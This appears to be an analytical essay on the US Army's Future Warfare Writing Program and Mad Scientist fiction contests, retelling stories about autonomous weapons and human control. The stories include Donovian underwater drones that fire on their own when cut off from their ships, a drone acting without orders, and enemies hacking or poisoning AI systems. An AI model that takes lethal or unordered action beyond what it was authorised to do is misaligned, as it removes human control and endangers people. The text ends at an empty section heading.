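# The US Army's Future Warfare Writing Program and its fiction about AI in war

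## What the program is and why the Army publishes fiction

The Future Warfare Writing Program is a US Army series of short stories and essays about future war. Army University Press, the Army's publishing house at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, runs the series and publishes it on a dedicated page of the website of *Military Review*, the Army's professional journal. The program began in 2016. Many of its stories feature soldiers alongside artificial intelligence (AI) systems, robots and autonomous weapons. It is separate from the Mad Scientist Initiative, another Army effort to study future conflict, which ran science fiction contests in 2016–17 and 2019.

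### Origins

The publishing house opened on 1 August 2015, shortly before the series began. The Army created it, under the name Army Press, by merging *Military Review* with the Combat Studies Institute, a publisher of military history. *Army Press opens on Fort Leavenworth* (Miller, 2015) described it as one of three directorates of Army University, which brings together much of the Army's schooling. Its first purpose had more to do with soldiers' careers than with the future. The Army was shrinking, promotion was uncertain, and Command Sgt. Maj. Micheal Clowser of Army University recommended publication as a way to stand out before a promotion board. Editors offered to coach inexperienced writers. Soldiers earned no money from publishing, according to the Army Times article *army press is a new way to get soldier memoirs research published* (2016). The house took its present name in 2017,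 according to Wikipedia's *United States Army Combined Arms Command*.

Fiction followed the next year. In *Calling all fiction writers. The Army wants to publish your work*, Tan (2016) described the program as new on 29 June 2016 and reported that the first piece had been published that month, with a second due in July. June 2016 is therefore the firmest date for the start of publication, though the call for submissions presumably went out earlier. The first piece, "It Ain't Much to Look At," had a subtitle about scouting and security work by a future cavalry troop in an armored brigade combat team, a formation built around tanks. The pairing of a short-story title with a subtitle suited to a staff paper suggests that the editors wanted fiction that addressed practical military questions.

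### From an unpredictable war to a short story

The U.S. Army's launch notice for the program began with the premise that the Army cannot predict whom it will fight, where, or beside which allies. The premise comes from *The U.S. Army Operating Concept* (2014), a pamphlet on how the Army expected to fight from 2020 to 2040. The Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the headquarters then responsible for the Army's training and its thinking about future forces, published the pamphlet. Its commander, Gen. David Perkins, wrote in the preface that the Army had to win in a "complex" world, and he defined complex as "not only unknown, but unknowable and constantly changing."

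Perkins did not take that definition literally. If nobody could know anything about the next war, planning for it would be pointless, and no story about it would be better than any other. In the same preface he quoted the historian Michael Howard, who held that nobody can precisely anticipate the character of a future conflict, but that an army must avoid being so wrong that it cannot adjust once the conflict comes. TRADOC also discussed specific threats: China and Russia as competing powers, Iran and North Korea as regional ones, and the Islamic State as an example of a terrorist organization that holds territory. It expected sixty percent of the world's population to live in cities by 2030, and it assumed that American technological advantages would shrink. But the Army could not predict which of these dangers it would meet or in what combination.

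Such a situation suits what planners call foresight, or systematic thinking about several possible futures. Forecasters instead assign probabilities to outcomes, and others can score those probabilities afterwards. A foresight exercise may be useful even if none of its futures happens, which makes it more tolerant of error than a forecast but also much harder to check.

The Press set out the rest of its argument in a notice on the website of the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The Army can imagine its next fight even though it cannot know what that fight will be. Fiction helps because a writer has to supply details, which let a reader follow a decision to its possible consequences. A planning paper might recommend, for example, that a battalion use unmanned vehicles for road reconnaissance. Someone writing a story about that battalion has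 to decide what the lieutenant does when the vehicles stop reporting, and what happens to the people relying on her. A writer can use this approach to project a current trend forward or to explore how a new invention might disrupt a familiar unit.

In the U.S. Army notice, Amanda Hemmingsen, the editor who managed the program, called fiction "a cousin to war-gaming" because both let people play out a scenario and prepare for it. August Cole, co-author of the 2015 war novel *Ghost Fleet*, said fiction lets people test ideas before the stakes are high.

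The Press's description of fiction as a cousin of wargaming is about right. In a wargame the opposing players choose their own moves, and rules or an umpire settle what works. In a story one author decides both sides' moves and their results, so the enemy cannot surprise the writer. The Army's official process also separated the two. When TRADOC listed the activities through which the Army would learn about its future force, it included wargames, experiments, exercises, simulations and studies, but not short stories. By comparing fiction to wargaming, the Press linked a new method of doubtful value to one the Army already trusted.

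Hemmingsen's second argument, which she made to Tan, was that writing fiction develops the imagination, and that a well-developed imagination helps a soldier adapt and think quickly. The aim was "more flexible thinkers." This also fits the Operating Concept, since TRADOC wanted leaders who could thrive in uncertainty and chaos. But this argument is about people, while the wargaming comparison is mostly about the scenarios. Soldiers might become more adaptable by writing stories that turn out to be wrong in every detail, and a shrewd story might not change how anyone thinks. Testing whether soldiers become more adaptable would require studying the writers and readers, while judging the scenarios would require comparing them with what later happened, or at least with what experts thought plausible.

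At the launch the Army cited three precedents, Hector Bywater's 1925 novel of a Pacific war, Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, and *Ghost Fleet*, but offered neither kind of evidence. Hemmingsen told Tan that the popularity of *Ghost Fleet* had stirred up interest in fiction as a tool for thinking and given the Army a chance to dispel the notion "that fiction is just for fun." So the Army started publishing stories in 2016 partly because many of its people had just read that novel.

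The program departed from its parent document in two ways. The Press asked contributors what warfare might look like in the latter half of the twenty-first century, while TRADOC's planning stopped at 2040. It also asked them to address the "multiple dilemmas" of the Operating Concept. The pamphlet uses that phrase for dilemmas that American forces impose on an enemy by threatening it from several directions at once, but the launch notice uses it for dilemmas that the Army itself could face. The change suits fiction, which needs characters with hard choices, and it let writers imagine the Army in trouble.

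### Who may write, and what

The early announcements differ on who could take part. According to the U.S. Army launch notice, the program was open to everyone, in the Army or not. Tan reported that it was open to all soldiers. The notice at the Modern War Institute opened the program to current and former members of the Defense Department, including the National Guard and reserves, and their dependents. Anyone else had to query the editors, who would decide case by case based on the person's expertise and writing.

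The conflict is smaller in practice, because the case-by-case clause allows the editors to accept a civilian with no Army connection. Still, the difference affects how to interpret the collection. Under an open call, a recurring theme might reflect how a broad public imagines war. If the editors mostly applied the narrower rule, it would more likely reflect the views of people who have served and their families. The 2016 announcements are a poor guide for writers today. The current rules are in the program's own submission guidelines, which Army University Press publishes on the *Military Review* site alongside those for ordinary articles, book reviews and war poetry.

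The early guidance for writers was light. Hemmingsen told Tan that submissions should be three to eight pages long and that soldiers could include photographs, sketches or graphics. Each piece had to start from a plausible reality, which could be geopolitical, legal, technical or organizational. From there the writer could go in any direction that raised questions about the future. A story about the law of war would qualify even if its technology was vague. Essays were welcome too, and Soldier Systems Daily's *Future Warfare Writing Program at Army University Press*, an undated post on a military equipment site, described separate fiction and nonfiction strands.

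Miller described the Press's review procedure in 2015, before the program existed. An editorial board read every submission for its relevance to the Army and the quality of its prose, and a further review determined where an accepted piece should appear. Writers whose pieces were rejected received suggested revisions and an offer to work with an editor and try again. Hemmingsen said the editors wanted fiction that would help people prepare for the future.

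### Whose views the stories express

*Military Review* publishes everything under a disclaimer in which Army University Press states that contributors' views are their own and "not necessarily those of" the university, the Army or any other part of the government.

TRADOC's Operating Concept distinguishes two official ways the Army sets out what it does and intends. Doctrine explains how current forces operate, and concepts describe how commanders might use future capabilities against the threats they anticipate. The program's short stories are neither, and no commander has to approve their contents as policy. A story in which a colonel lets a machine choose its own targets and wins the battle is not evidence that the Army plans to fight that way, nor is a story in which the machine kills the wrong people an official admission that such weapons are unsafe.

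Publication still indicates that Army editors, by their own criteria, thought a story's question worth a professional reader's time. The phrase "not necessarily" also allows that a story and a policy may agree. Many contributors may be writing about their employer, for no pay, in a venue that Clowser recommended as an aid to promotion. That could discourage stories that make the Army look bad, although nothing in Hemmingsen's criteria rules them out.

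### The program in 2026

In June 2025, nine years after the program began, Army University Press still featured the collection on the *Military Review* home page and linked to the submission guidelines. This is good evidence that the series was still open, but a link can stay on a menu long after editors stop accepting work, so it is weak evidence of activity. It also does not show whether the series is still accepting and publishing new pieces in late 2026.

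Since then the Army has reorganized the commands above the Press. It inactivated TRADOC on 26 September 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*). The successor, Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), began work in Austin, Texas, on 2 October. Its subordinates include the Combined Arms Command (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). The Combined Arms Command is the renamed Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth (Woode, 2025, *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command*), and its responsibilities include doctrine, training and education.

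The Press belongs to Army University, and Wikipedia treats its work as part of the Combined Arms Command's, which would put T2COM at the top of the chain. But Army University has changed. Morris (2026), in *USAWOCC changes command at Fort Rucker*, reports that by July 2026 Maj. Gen. Trevor Bredenkamp was president and commanding general of both Army University and Carlisle Barracks, the Pennsylvania post that houses the Army War College. Wikipedia's *Army University* still places the Press at Fort Leavenworth, but it cites a page last consulted in 2023. Most likely, the Press remains in Kansas and answers to Army University, and through it to T2COM. It is less certain whether the Combined Arms Command still sits between Army University and T2COM.

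### Machines and the human "loop"

The science and technology appendix of TRADOC's Operating Concept had given writers plenty of material about machines. TRADOC expected AI to enable autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that could learn, and tools that would help leaders make decisions quickly. It foresaw robots at every level from the squad to the brigade. Some would carry supplies or map tunnels, and a single operator would assign tasks to a mixed team of ground robots and drones. TRADOC also wanted fewer soldiers per robot, and ground robots that did not need constant instructions.

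In the appendix, TRADOC also warned that no technology was a "silver bullet," that machines must fit soldiers and not the reverse, and that designers should anticipate enemy countermeasures. It wanted systems that "degrade gracefully," meaning they lose functions gradually under attack instead of failing all at once. But TRADOC's passage on autonomous systems left open who would decide to fire.

That decision separates an autonomous weapon from other advanced machines. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A drone that flies itself home after a soldier has chosen and struck the target does not meet the definition, however sophisticated its navigation. In discussions of such weapons, the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A human *in the loop* must approve each engagement, while a human *on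 the loop* supervises a machine that proceeds by itself and can stop it if necessary.

Suppose an armed robot guarding a road identifies an approaching truck as hostile. If a sergeant is in the loop, the robot waits for her approval before firing. If she is on the loop, it fires unless she intervenes. The two arrangements may look alike while she is watching and has time to think. But if the radio fails or she is busy elsewhere, the robot holds its fire in the first arrangement and shoots in the second, unless its designers have built in some other safeguard. A weapon with a person on the loop therefore still counts as autonomous, because it can attack without further human action.

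TRADOC, writing about unmanned ground systems in general and not armed ones specifically, considered it critical that soldiers be able to "passively control or over-watch multiple assets simultaneously." With armed robots, however, passive oversight means supervising from on the loop, and every robot added to the sergeant's charge leaves her less time to consider each truck. The extreme case is a swarm, in which many drones or robots coordinate with one another while a person directs them as a group. The operator may have time to decide whether to send the swarm, but very little time to decide anything after that.

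## The program's stories and how they portray AI

Gary E. Phillips's *Soldier 2040: Cyber Specialists & Future Force Structure*, a story from the program's first year, follows Bob, a soldier who directs a group of robots, through the last minutes before an assault on a suspected nuclear weapons store. Phillips knew the Army's thinking about the future from his work there. He was a senior intelligence adviser at TRADOC when the story appeared in 2016, and he had ended his active career in command of the National Ground Intelligence Center in Charlottesville, Virginia.

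Nine years later, Lt. Col. Graham Williams (2025) imagined a much harsher battlefield in *Uncertain Future*. Army University Press published the serial, but it may not belong to the program. Two works, neither of them an essay, cannot support any claim about the archive as a whole. They are worth comparing because both authors had to imagine an enemy who gets into the networks that connect soldiers to their machines.

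### Bob's mission

Bob belongs to a "Lancer" squad, whose members have neural implants, along with chemical and physical enhancements that increase their endurance and mental sharpness. The Army uploads skills directly into their brains so that each of them can do several jobs. In Phillips's story, the Army now needs soldiers with more than one or two skills because low birth rates have shrunk the supply of recruits across the industrialized world, and young people who live largely in virtual reality are in poor physical condition.

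On this mission Bob is both the fires specialist, who directs the squad's rockets, and the combat engineer, who is responsible for breaching obstacles and clearing explosives. He can do both jobs because, while he concentrates on the shooting, AI modules in the robotic engineer vehicles interpret his intent about which tasks matter most. In this future the Army needs AI largely because it is short of people.

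Three unmanned engineer vehicles and two unmanned rocket launchers follow the squad's transport on an "electronic leash," and smaller robots form a protective ring on the ground and in the air. The route runs through the slums of a huge city. Antennas in the walls of the makeshift houses connect the district to a worldwide network, so everything the squad does becomes public. The enemy scans the squad's computers and implants for weaknesses. Bob has left his digital assistant in garrison. Hackers broke into it on the last mission, and afterwards defaced family photographs appeared online and threats came over his home entertainment system.

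Drones the size of dragonflies land on the windows of the objective and let Bob look inside. He sees only a few people, and two armed robots disguised as wrecks covering the gate. Ten kilometers out, the squad leader orders the attack with a thought. The launchers stop and brace themselves, and Bob starts putting the targets in order. Then the squad's cyber specialist, the "Black Knight," hits a kill switch that cuts the power to one launcher. The launcher had been responding too slowly, and when he investigated, he found that an intruder had changed its arming permissions, so Bob would have been firing duds.

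The Black Knight needs about three minutes to remove the bad code, restore the system and leave some hostile code of his own for the attackers. Bob then completes his fire plan in ninety seconds, sends it to the squad and the engineer vehicles, runs a last check and switches from standby to execute. Phillips ends the story there, before anyone fires.

### What Bob decides and what the machines decide

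The squad leader decides whether to attack, and Bob decides what to hit, in what order and to what effect. He wants the armed robots destroyed, the gate and doors breached, and the barracks on the south side suppressed. The drones and engineer vehicles supply the targets, and once Bob has thought of an effect, the weapons systems choose the launcher, warhead and fuze. The rocket launchers are not autonomous weapons, because Bob is in the loop and selects what they attack.

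He is in it only briefly, however, and he approves a list. Phillips does not give its length, but ninety seconds for a whole assault leaves little time to question any one entry. The choice of warhead also matters more than Phillips suggests. Suppressing a barracks means keeping the people inside from fighting back, which may not require killing them. A launcher that picked a warhead big enough to bring down the building would destroy the barracks rather than suppress it, and nobody in the story reviews that choice.

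The engineer vehicles have a different kind of freedom. Bob thinks of his work with them as "Mission Command for robot swarms." Mission command is the Army's term for leadership in which a commander explains what a unit must achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to work out how. It depends on subordinates understanding what the commander meant. Human subordinates can ask when they are unsure and object when they think an order is a mistake. Phillips does not show whether his robots can do either, and because he stops at "execute," readers never find out whether the robots understood Bob correctly. Army writers have since discussed the subject at greater length, including Theo Lipsky in an essay on mission command in the age of AI in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers* (2026).

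The enemy robots at the gate come closest to autonomous weapons, although Phillips does not say whether a person controls them. Bob recognizes the ambush because their fusion power packs are giving off energy. A robot's pack shuts down when the robot stops working, to prevent a radiation hazard, and Phillips connects such safety features to an international convention amended in 2032. He evidently expected states to agree on rules for combat robots. The rules he describes concern hazards like radiation, and landmines are remembered as the precedent. He mentions no rules about who may decide to fire.

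Phillips set one limit on delegation to machines. Assault robots normally do all the dangerous work, but soldiers in powered exoskeletons will enter the nuclear site themselves to make sure that things go to plan. He apparently trusted the robots less where a mistake could be catastrophic.

In Phillips's 2040, the most striking gains in ability are human. Soldiers absorb plans in seconds and see through more than a hundred sensors, while the AI sorts tasks and matches warheads to targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*, an essay in another of the Press's journals, Command Sgt. Maj. Eduardo Carranza (2025) notes that some experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence and others doubt that it ever will. Carranza could leave that question open in an essay, but Phillips had to decide how capable the AI would be to depict a working squad, and he gave it modest abilities.

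He also left the planning to Bob. The military has since tried machines in that role. Richards and Arrington (2026) report in *The Machine Staff* that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. In a present-day version of the story, the AI might propose the fire plan and Bob might approve it. Bob would still be in the loop, but he would have the same ninety seconds to judge a plan whose reasoning was not his own.

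### What goes wrong

Small things go wrong throughout the story. Some soldiers' brains cannot absorb information as fast as the implants deliver it, so the squad also uses ordinary displays, which are slower but more reliable. Bob once broke his arm when a hovercraft fan failed, and the Army refused him a Purple Heart because poor maintenance does not count as enemy action. Microscopic robots in his uniform stabilized the arm. Soldiers tell a story about such robots eating a man's liver, but Bob does not believe it. Phillips expected future equipment to break down much as present equipment does, which makes his squad more believable than its technology.

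The AI makes no mistakes of its own, though, such as misreading Bob's intent or taking a civilian for a fighter. The one serious failure comes from enemy tampering, and Phillips chose a mild form of it. Dud rockets would endanger the squad by leaving the hidden guns intact, but they would be less likely to kill a bystander than a live rocket sent to the wrong place. An intruder who could rewrite arming permissions might then try to change the target list.

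Bob is busy with targets and does not notice the intrusion. The Black Knight catches it because watching the systems is his job. As the subtitle suggests, Phillips wants the reader to conclude that a squad with networked weapons needs its own cyber specialist, close enough to cut the power within seconds. This is a sensible answer for a sergeant with too many robots to watch, since one person can use the weapons while another checks that the squad still controls them. But it requires another soldier, in an army that turned to robots and implants because it had too few soldiers.

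The remedy depends on some luck, because the intruder's code slowed the launcher enough for an alert person to notice. A more careful intruder might have left no delay. After the repair, Bob checks that all systems are back on line and carries on. But he relies on information from those same systems, and someone who could change the arming permissions might be able to falsify a status report too. Nobody in the squad considers this. Phillips needed a problem that a competent specialist could solve in three minutes, and real intrusions may be harder to solve.

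### Phillips's afterword

Phillips added two paragraphs in his own voice. He expected soldiers in 2040 to still rely on fire and maneuver, which means shooting at an enemy while moving against him. The main change would be that ever fewer soldiers could destroy more, and do it faster, a trend he traced from the First World War to Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. By 2040, he thought, a squad of around ten soldiers might match the destructive power of a battalion, or even of a brigade, which has thousands.

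He also thought this power would spread beyond armies. Companies might develop neural implants for immersive gaming, and non-state groups could then use them to master weapons that rival a national army's. An implant might help someone control rockets, but these groups would still need the rockets, fuel and maintenance, which the argument does not adequately address. The hackers in Phillips's story are more plausible because they need little more than skill and a connection.

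He said the ethics of biological enhancement were outside his subject, but still warned that other countries might go further than the United States, which would then have to choose between keeping up and standing by its ethics. The warning does not address whether the enhancements would give enough military advantage to make that choice necessary. He ended by asking readers how they would handle such a world.

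The story has more about enhancement than its afterword suggests. In Phillips's future history, Congress legalizes enhancement on condition that every change can be reversed if the soldier asks or leaves the service. This protects soldiers who might regret their enhancements, but lawmakers do not foresee that most will want to keep them. Veterans take their advantages into civilian life, and a group of them causes a scandal in professional football in 2027. Congress makes reversal compulsory in 2032, too late for those who have already left. This short account of how a safeguard can fail is the best part of the story.

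Phillips did not consider whether a soldier could refuse the implants, or what the Army may do with the records of mental activity it collects from recruits at selection events, which have 2,000 participants at a time. The afterword also does not discuss the ethics of leaving decisions to machines.

### The dates that have passed

In the story, Congress legalizes the enhancement of soldiers in 2022 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, and the Army creates the "Advanced Special Forces" in 2025. Neither event happened. The Army did undergo a major reorganization in 2025, which eliminated TRADOC, the command Phillips had worked for.

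The third date is odder, because Bob looks back on 2020 as a time "when robots were just an idea," which was already untrue when Phillips wrote it. *Robotics revolutionary*, Roth's profile of the defense analyst Paul Scharre, traces his interest in robots to his service as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, where he saw how they could reduce the toll from roadside bombs. By the spring of 2019 the Army was testing vehicles that leaders in the field could switch to remote operation, as Knodell (2019) reported from an exercise in the Pacific Northwest in *How Robots and Drones Might Be Used in Future Wars*. Phillips, a former commander of an Army intelligence center, almost certainly knew about bomb-disposal robots. Perhaps he meant only swarms that take orders by intent, or perhaps the mistake is Bob's, since a soldier in his twenties in 2040 would have been a small child in 2020.

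Phillips was more accurate about the general direction of events. After research in Germany, Poland and Ukraine in the summer of 2025, the Modern War Institute concluded in *The MWI Autonomy Papers* that unmanned systems had become central to modern war. But Phillips deserves only modest credit, because the Army, his employer, already expected this, and he was dramatizing its plans at least as much as he was predicting. Bob's job is close to the one that TRADOC had outlined for robot operators in 2014. In March 2017 the Army released a strategy on robotic and autonomous systems. Its proposals included swarms of robots scouting ahead of troops in exoskeletons, according to Army News Service's *‘Mad scientists’ Discuss Emerging Tech as Army Releases Strategy* (2017).

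The wrong dates do not refute the story, because the program never asked for predictions. The U.S. Army's *Army Press launches Future Warfare Writing Program* called the series a forum for "thought experiments," and a thought experiment makes a conditional claim. Phillips's claim is roughly that if a squad fights through networked robots, an enemy will attack the network, and the squad will need someone who can detect the attack and disconnect a machine. That could be true even though Congress did not pass the story's law in 2022. The dates make the setting feel solid, but the argument would be the same if Phillips had moved them all back twenty years.

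If readers don't hold a wrong date against the author, they shouldn't treat a correct one as evidence of foresight either. They can still judge whether the consequences follow from the premises, for example, whether a delay would really reveal an intruder or whether a squad could rely on a constant flow of data during a fight. They can also judge the afterword as an ordinary forecast, because in it Phillips wrote in his own voice about what 2040 would probably be like.

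### "Uncertain Future" and the loss of the network

Williams doubted that data would flow constantly. GovWhitePapers, an online catalogue of government documents, lists three installments of his serial under Army University Press, without mentioning the program. It dates the second to August 2025 and the other two to September. According to the catalogue's summaries, all three are about fighting an enemy who can watch almost everything and can jam or intercept radio signals.

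In the first installment, units may connect to their networks only during short windows. Command posts spread out, camouflage themselves and keep their emissions low, because any signal can help an enemy aim a precision weapon. Supply problems slow operations. Commanders give up constant movement and try to gain control in phases, relying on deception and information more than on massed formations.

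Williams's second installment focuses more on soldiers in the field, who live in concealed positions and send orders by runner or on physical media. The enemy looks for them with drone swarms and civilian reconnaissance teams, floods the airwaves with signals, and uses loitering munitions, flying weapons that circle an area until a target appears. Artillery and ground attacks follow. Units even have to ration electrical power.

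In the third, a division defends itself against probing attacks by drone swarms, scouts, hackers and armored vehicles. Predictive analytics software uses data from sensors across the battlefield to help the defenders anticipate attacks. The division loses communications for a time but blunts the assault with long-range fire. Despite this victory, Williams warns that the enemy may have penetrated the division's systems more deeply than anyone realizes and may still be collecting its information.

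AI plays a smaller part in this serial than in Phillips's story. The analytics inform human commanders. The summaries describe no friendly software choosing a target, and they leave open whether the enemy's swarms and loitering munitions choose their own. Williams's lesson is mainly that a force needs discipline to survive, which means staying hidden, dispersed and able to command when its links fail.

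Bob's squad would not last long under these conditions. Its vehicles and drones continuously transmit status reports and pictures, and its leader gives orders over a wireless link. Phillips foresaw the surveillance, since the slum's antennas make every move public. But in his story exposure leads to hacking and harassment, while in Williams's it leads to artillery fire. Phillips also arranged for control of the rockets to pass to other squad members if Bob and the leader were out of action, which is a good precaution against casualties but would not help against jamming.

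A network that works only at intervals limits human control. If the launchers must wait for Bob to approve each target, they sit idle between communication windows. He could send his whole list in one short burst, as he nearly does already, but he could not call off a strike if a family walked up to the gate a minute later. The Army could also make the launchers autonomous while he is out of contact. Jamming therefore gives commanders a military reason to hand machines the decision that Phillips reserved for a person. Williams's soldiers instead accept slower communication by using runners and physical media, although a runner is little help in stopping a drone in flight.

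The contrast between Phillips and Williams is weak evidence that Army opinion changed between 2016 and 2025. Phillips wrote about one squad raiding a lightly held site, and Williams wrote about large formations facing a powerful army, so some of the difference would exist even if the two men held the same views. The war in Ukraine probably influenced the later work, because drones and jamming have been prominent there. Concern about enemy countermeasures was also not new, since TRADOC had raised it before either man wrote.

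The two authors differ most clearly in how they portray the aftermath of a cyberattack. The Black Knight finds the bad code, removes it and declares the launcher fit to fire, and nothing that happens gives Bob reason to doubt him. In Williams's story, the division wins its battle without knowing whether the intruder has gone. It therefore can't be sure of its AI either, because predictive software depends on sensor data. An enemy might read that data to learn what the defenders expect, or alter it to control what they expect next.

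## Recurring scenarios in the Army's science fiction contests

Phillips and Williams both imagined an enemy inside the network, but two authors are too few to show how common that idea is. The Mad Scientist science fiction contests are a larger sample. TRADOC received 156 stories in the first and 77 in the second, and civilians could enter both.

The contests overlapped with the Future Warfare Writing Program but were separate from it. The call for the first contest, the U.S. Army's *Warfare 2030-2050*, listed the Army Press and the online *Small Wars Journal* as outlets for the chosen stories. Some entrants saw a closer tie, and Macaulay and Stevenson (2017) named both the Mad Scientist Initiative and the program on the title page of their entry, *Smoke, Mirrors and Mayhem*. NSI, the research firm where both worked, described the contest as part of the program when introducing an interview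 with them. That was probably loose wording, since TRADOC ran the contest and its staff judged the entries, while the Army Press offered an outlet.

*Small Wars Journal* published leading entries from the first contest, listed in *U.S. Army TRADOC Science Fiction Writing Contest* (2017), and semi-finalists from the second, listed in *Mad Scientist* (2019). The Modern War Institute published the 2019 winner and other finalists. NSI posted Macaulay and Stevenson's story, and the Army put more than 100 of the 2017 entries online, according to the U.S. Army's *The Future Battlefield*. The contest stories are therefore poor evidence of what the program's own editors liked.

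### What TRADOC asked for and what it received

TRADOC launched the first contest in November 2016, inspired by a 1956 article in *ARMY* magazine, according to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). Any adult could submit up to 5,000 words on warfare between 2030 and 2050. The U.S. Army's *Mad Scientist Writing Competition Flyer* asked for "unorthodox" ideas that the Army was not already considering.

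Shabro and Winer (2017), in *U.S. Army TRADOC Mad Scientist Sci-Fi Stories*, summarized the results for the organizers. Entries came from authors in ten countries, including Russia and Ukraine. Drones appeared most often, ranging from tiny to as big as ships, and they frequently swarmed and acted autonomously. Displays that lay information over what a soldier sees were the next most common, followed by human enhancement, from stimulant pills to implants and genetic modification. The AI in the stories taught itself, controlled weapons and helped commanders decide. People trusted it, and in a few stories it was sentient. Sensors were everywhere, so armies competed to hide from and find each other. Small units received more authority because events moved so fast.

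Shabro and Winer gave no counts, so "most commonly" could mean nearly every story or only a third of them. They also wrote that the entrants had delivered ideas beyond what the Army was considering. Their list does not support this very well, since TRADOC had already written about robots, learning machines and AI decision aids in 2014. The entries may still have contained unorthodox ideas, but pooling them to find recurring themes is a poor way to look for such ideas because it leaves out any that only one writer had.

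TRADOC supplied the scenario for the second contest. The Daily Illuminator's *Mad Scientist Writing Contest* (2019), a post on a game publisher's site, reproduced the prompt. In it, the fictional country of Donovia, a wealthy near-peer of the United States, invades its neighbor Otso, an American ally, on 17 March 2030, and the United States has to intervene. Writers could describe the events before the battle, the battle, or the lessons learned afterwards. The science fiction author David Brin was the senior judge.

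### Trusting a machine teammate

In *The Weapons of World War Four* (Hammerquist, 2017), from the first contest, six specialists take 106 drones into a village where they expect an ambush. Six of the drones are ten-legged machines that sniff out explosives. The team treats one of these, Odie, as a pet. Odie always takes charge of the others, and nobody on the team, which includes four people with doctorates, can explain why.

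After the specialists win the gunfight, the villagers defeat them. A woman stabs one of them, and others attack with slingshots, whose stones fly too slowly to trigger the sensors in the team's armor. An explosion brings a wall down on all six. Thirty seconds later, Odie sets off toward the base, and the sniffer drones spread out in a line to relay the team's radio signals. No one ordered this. Campbell, who looks after the drones, is sure that Odie arranged it, although her display is too damaged to confirm this. Another soldier promises to paint a medal on Odie.

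Hammerquist presents Odie's initiative as loyalty. The soldiers have some reason for trusting Odie, which has served them well before. But they do not know what causes the behavior, and a drone that can decide to fetch help could also decide to leave a minefield half searched.

*Angry Engineer* (Hranek, 2019), a semi-finalist in the second contest, gives a better warning about trust. American surveillance software watches Donovia's forces gather on the border, matches the movements to many it has seen before, and labels them routine. The human analysts have come to depend on the software, so they report the same, and the invasion surprises them. A system's good record is least useful as a guide to its reliability when something new is happening, and an army needs the warning most at those times.

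An enemy may also feed the software bad data. Chadwick (2019), in *Mad Science Fiction*, has Donovia pollute American sensors and intelligence sources. The Americans respond with algorithms they call "explainable," because people now need to know where the data came from. Knowing the origin would help them discard data from a source they know is bad. It would help less if someone had secretly altered a sensor they still trusted, which is the problem Williams leaves his division with.

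### Fighting when the network fails

*The Defense of Gipper's Twist* (Toronto, 2017) follows a lieutenant who fights the same battle several times. He has three days to protect a space-elevator station in Panama before an official opening, with twelve soldiers, thirty robots, armed drones and automatic mortars, all linked by one control network. He wears glasses from his father instead of the Army's unreliable display, and he lets the station's foreman try them on. That night the network fails during an attack. He finds his radio, and his soldiers mark targets with lasers for the drones, but he ignores the limits on heavy fire and wrecks the railway he came to protect. Afterwards a soldier traces the intrusion to the glasses, which now have a small metal bead stuck to the frame.

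Then he wakes up on the plane with another chance. This time he guards the network, but the attackers use handheld jammers, so his aircraft can find them but not target them. A robot stuns a woman who is running from the station. Her phone contains videos of workers wounded by his mortars, and other videos are already on social media. He concludes that knowing where the enemy is does not tell him what the enemy wants. On the third attempt he relies more on foot patrols and on learning who lives in the village.

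Repeating the battle lets Toronto change a few decisions and follow the results, which makes the story more like a wargame than most fiction is, but he still decided what the enemy would do each time. Ernest Swinton, a British officer, used the same device in 1904 in *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, and Toronto's lieutenant asks who hasn't read it.

In a 2019 finalist story by Hal Wilson, published by the Modern War Institute, the network works, but using it is dangerous. Col. Peter Rubio has 935 troops to hold off an armored brigade. He commands them by field telephone and runner because Donovian artillery targets electronic signals. When shells hit a group of his drone operators, probably killing four, he orders the other drone sections to go dark, giving up some of his best anti-tank weapons.

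A British consultant, Jonathan Roper, has a substitute. His firm has taken over every Otsoan farm robot that has a camera, and its AI combines the pictures into targets for guided rockets. This is a clever way around jamming and detection, since the enemy has little reason to suspect a machine that harvests macadamia nuts. The farmers do not know that their equipment is being used in the war, and one who finds nine of his robots destroyed cannot understand why they were out. When Rubio asks whether he should worry about the law, Roper lists his firm's political connections, and nobody in the conversation asks how the AI will distinguish a soldier from a farmhand.

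Wilson's and Toronto's soldiers can still use a telephone or a radio, but troops who have relied on AI for years might not remember how to do the work it did for them. Hernandez, Sousa Pereira and colleagues addressed this problem in *Army Mad Scientist · Multi-Media Contest*, an entry to a more recent contest. They proposed autonomy that operators can turn up or down, and a system that keeps people sharp enough to take over when the technology fails.

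### An enemy with looser rules

*Angry Engineer* is written as an official report on the battle for Otso, with 24 lessons. The Americans open by jamming and hacking Donovia's communications before dawn on 1 April. The attack also cuts off four Donovian underwater drones, called Lurkers, from their parent ships, and their AI wrongly concludes that the ships have been sunk. One fires a torpedo into the aircraft carrier USS *Ronald Reagan* and kills more than 1,000 of the crew. The American task force fires on all ten Donovian warships in the area, a second Lurker cuts a destroyer in two, and by the afternoon the two countries are destroying each other's satellites and power grids. They stop just short of a nuclear exchange.

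Hranek attributes the escalation to a difference in rules. American weapons fire only with a person's authorization, while Donovia's attack when their link is broken. The American rule therefore protects Americans only from their own weapons, and it leaves those weapons idle when someone jams the link, as Bob's launchers would be. Hranek partly acknowledges these limits. His first lesson is to keep people in the decision, but his seventh lists complete independence as one option for American combat drones whose controllers cannot safely stay close.

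Weigand wrote in the *Army Times* that the story shows how removing human authority over lethal force can lead to escalation, but the plot only partly supports this lesson. On land, a human commander in full control of his guns makes the same mistake as the Lurkers. He leads a Donovian brigade and has lost touch with his headquarters. When he sees American troops approaching to rescue a pilot, he assumes they have come to start a war and opens fire. Both he and the Lurkers lacked a safe rule for what to do when cut off.

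### Decisions too fast to follow

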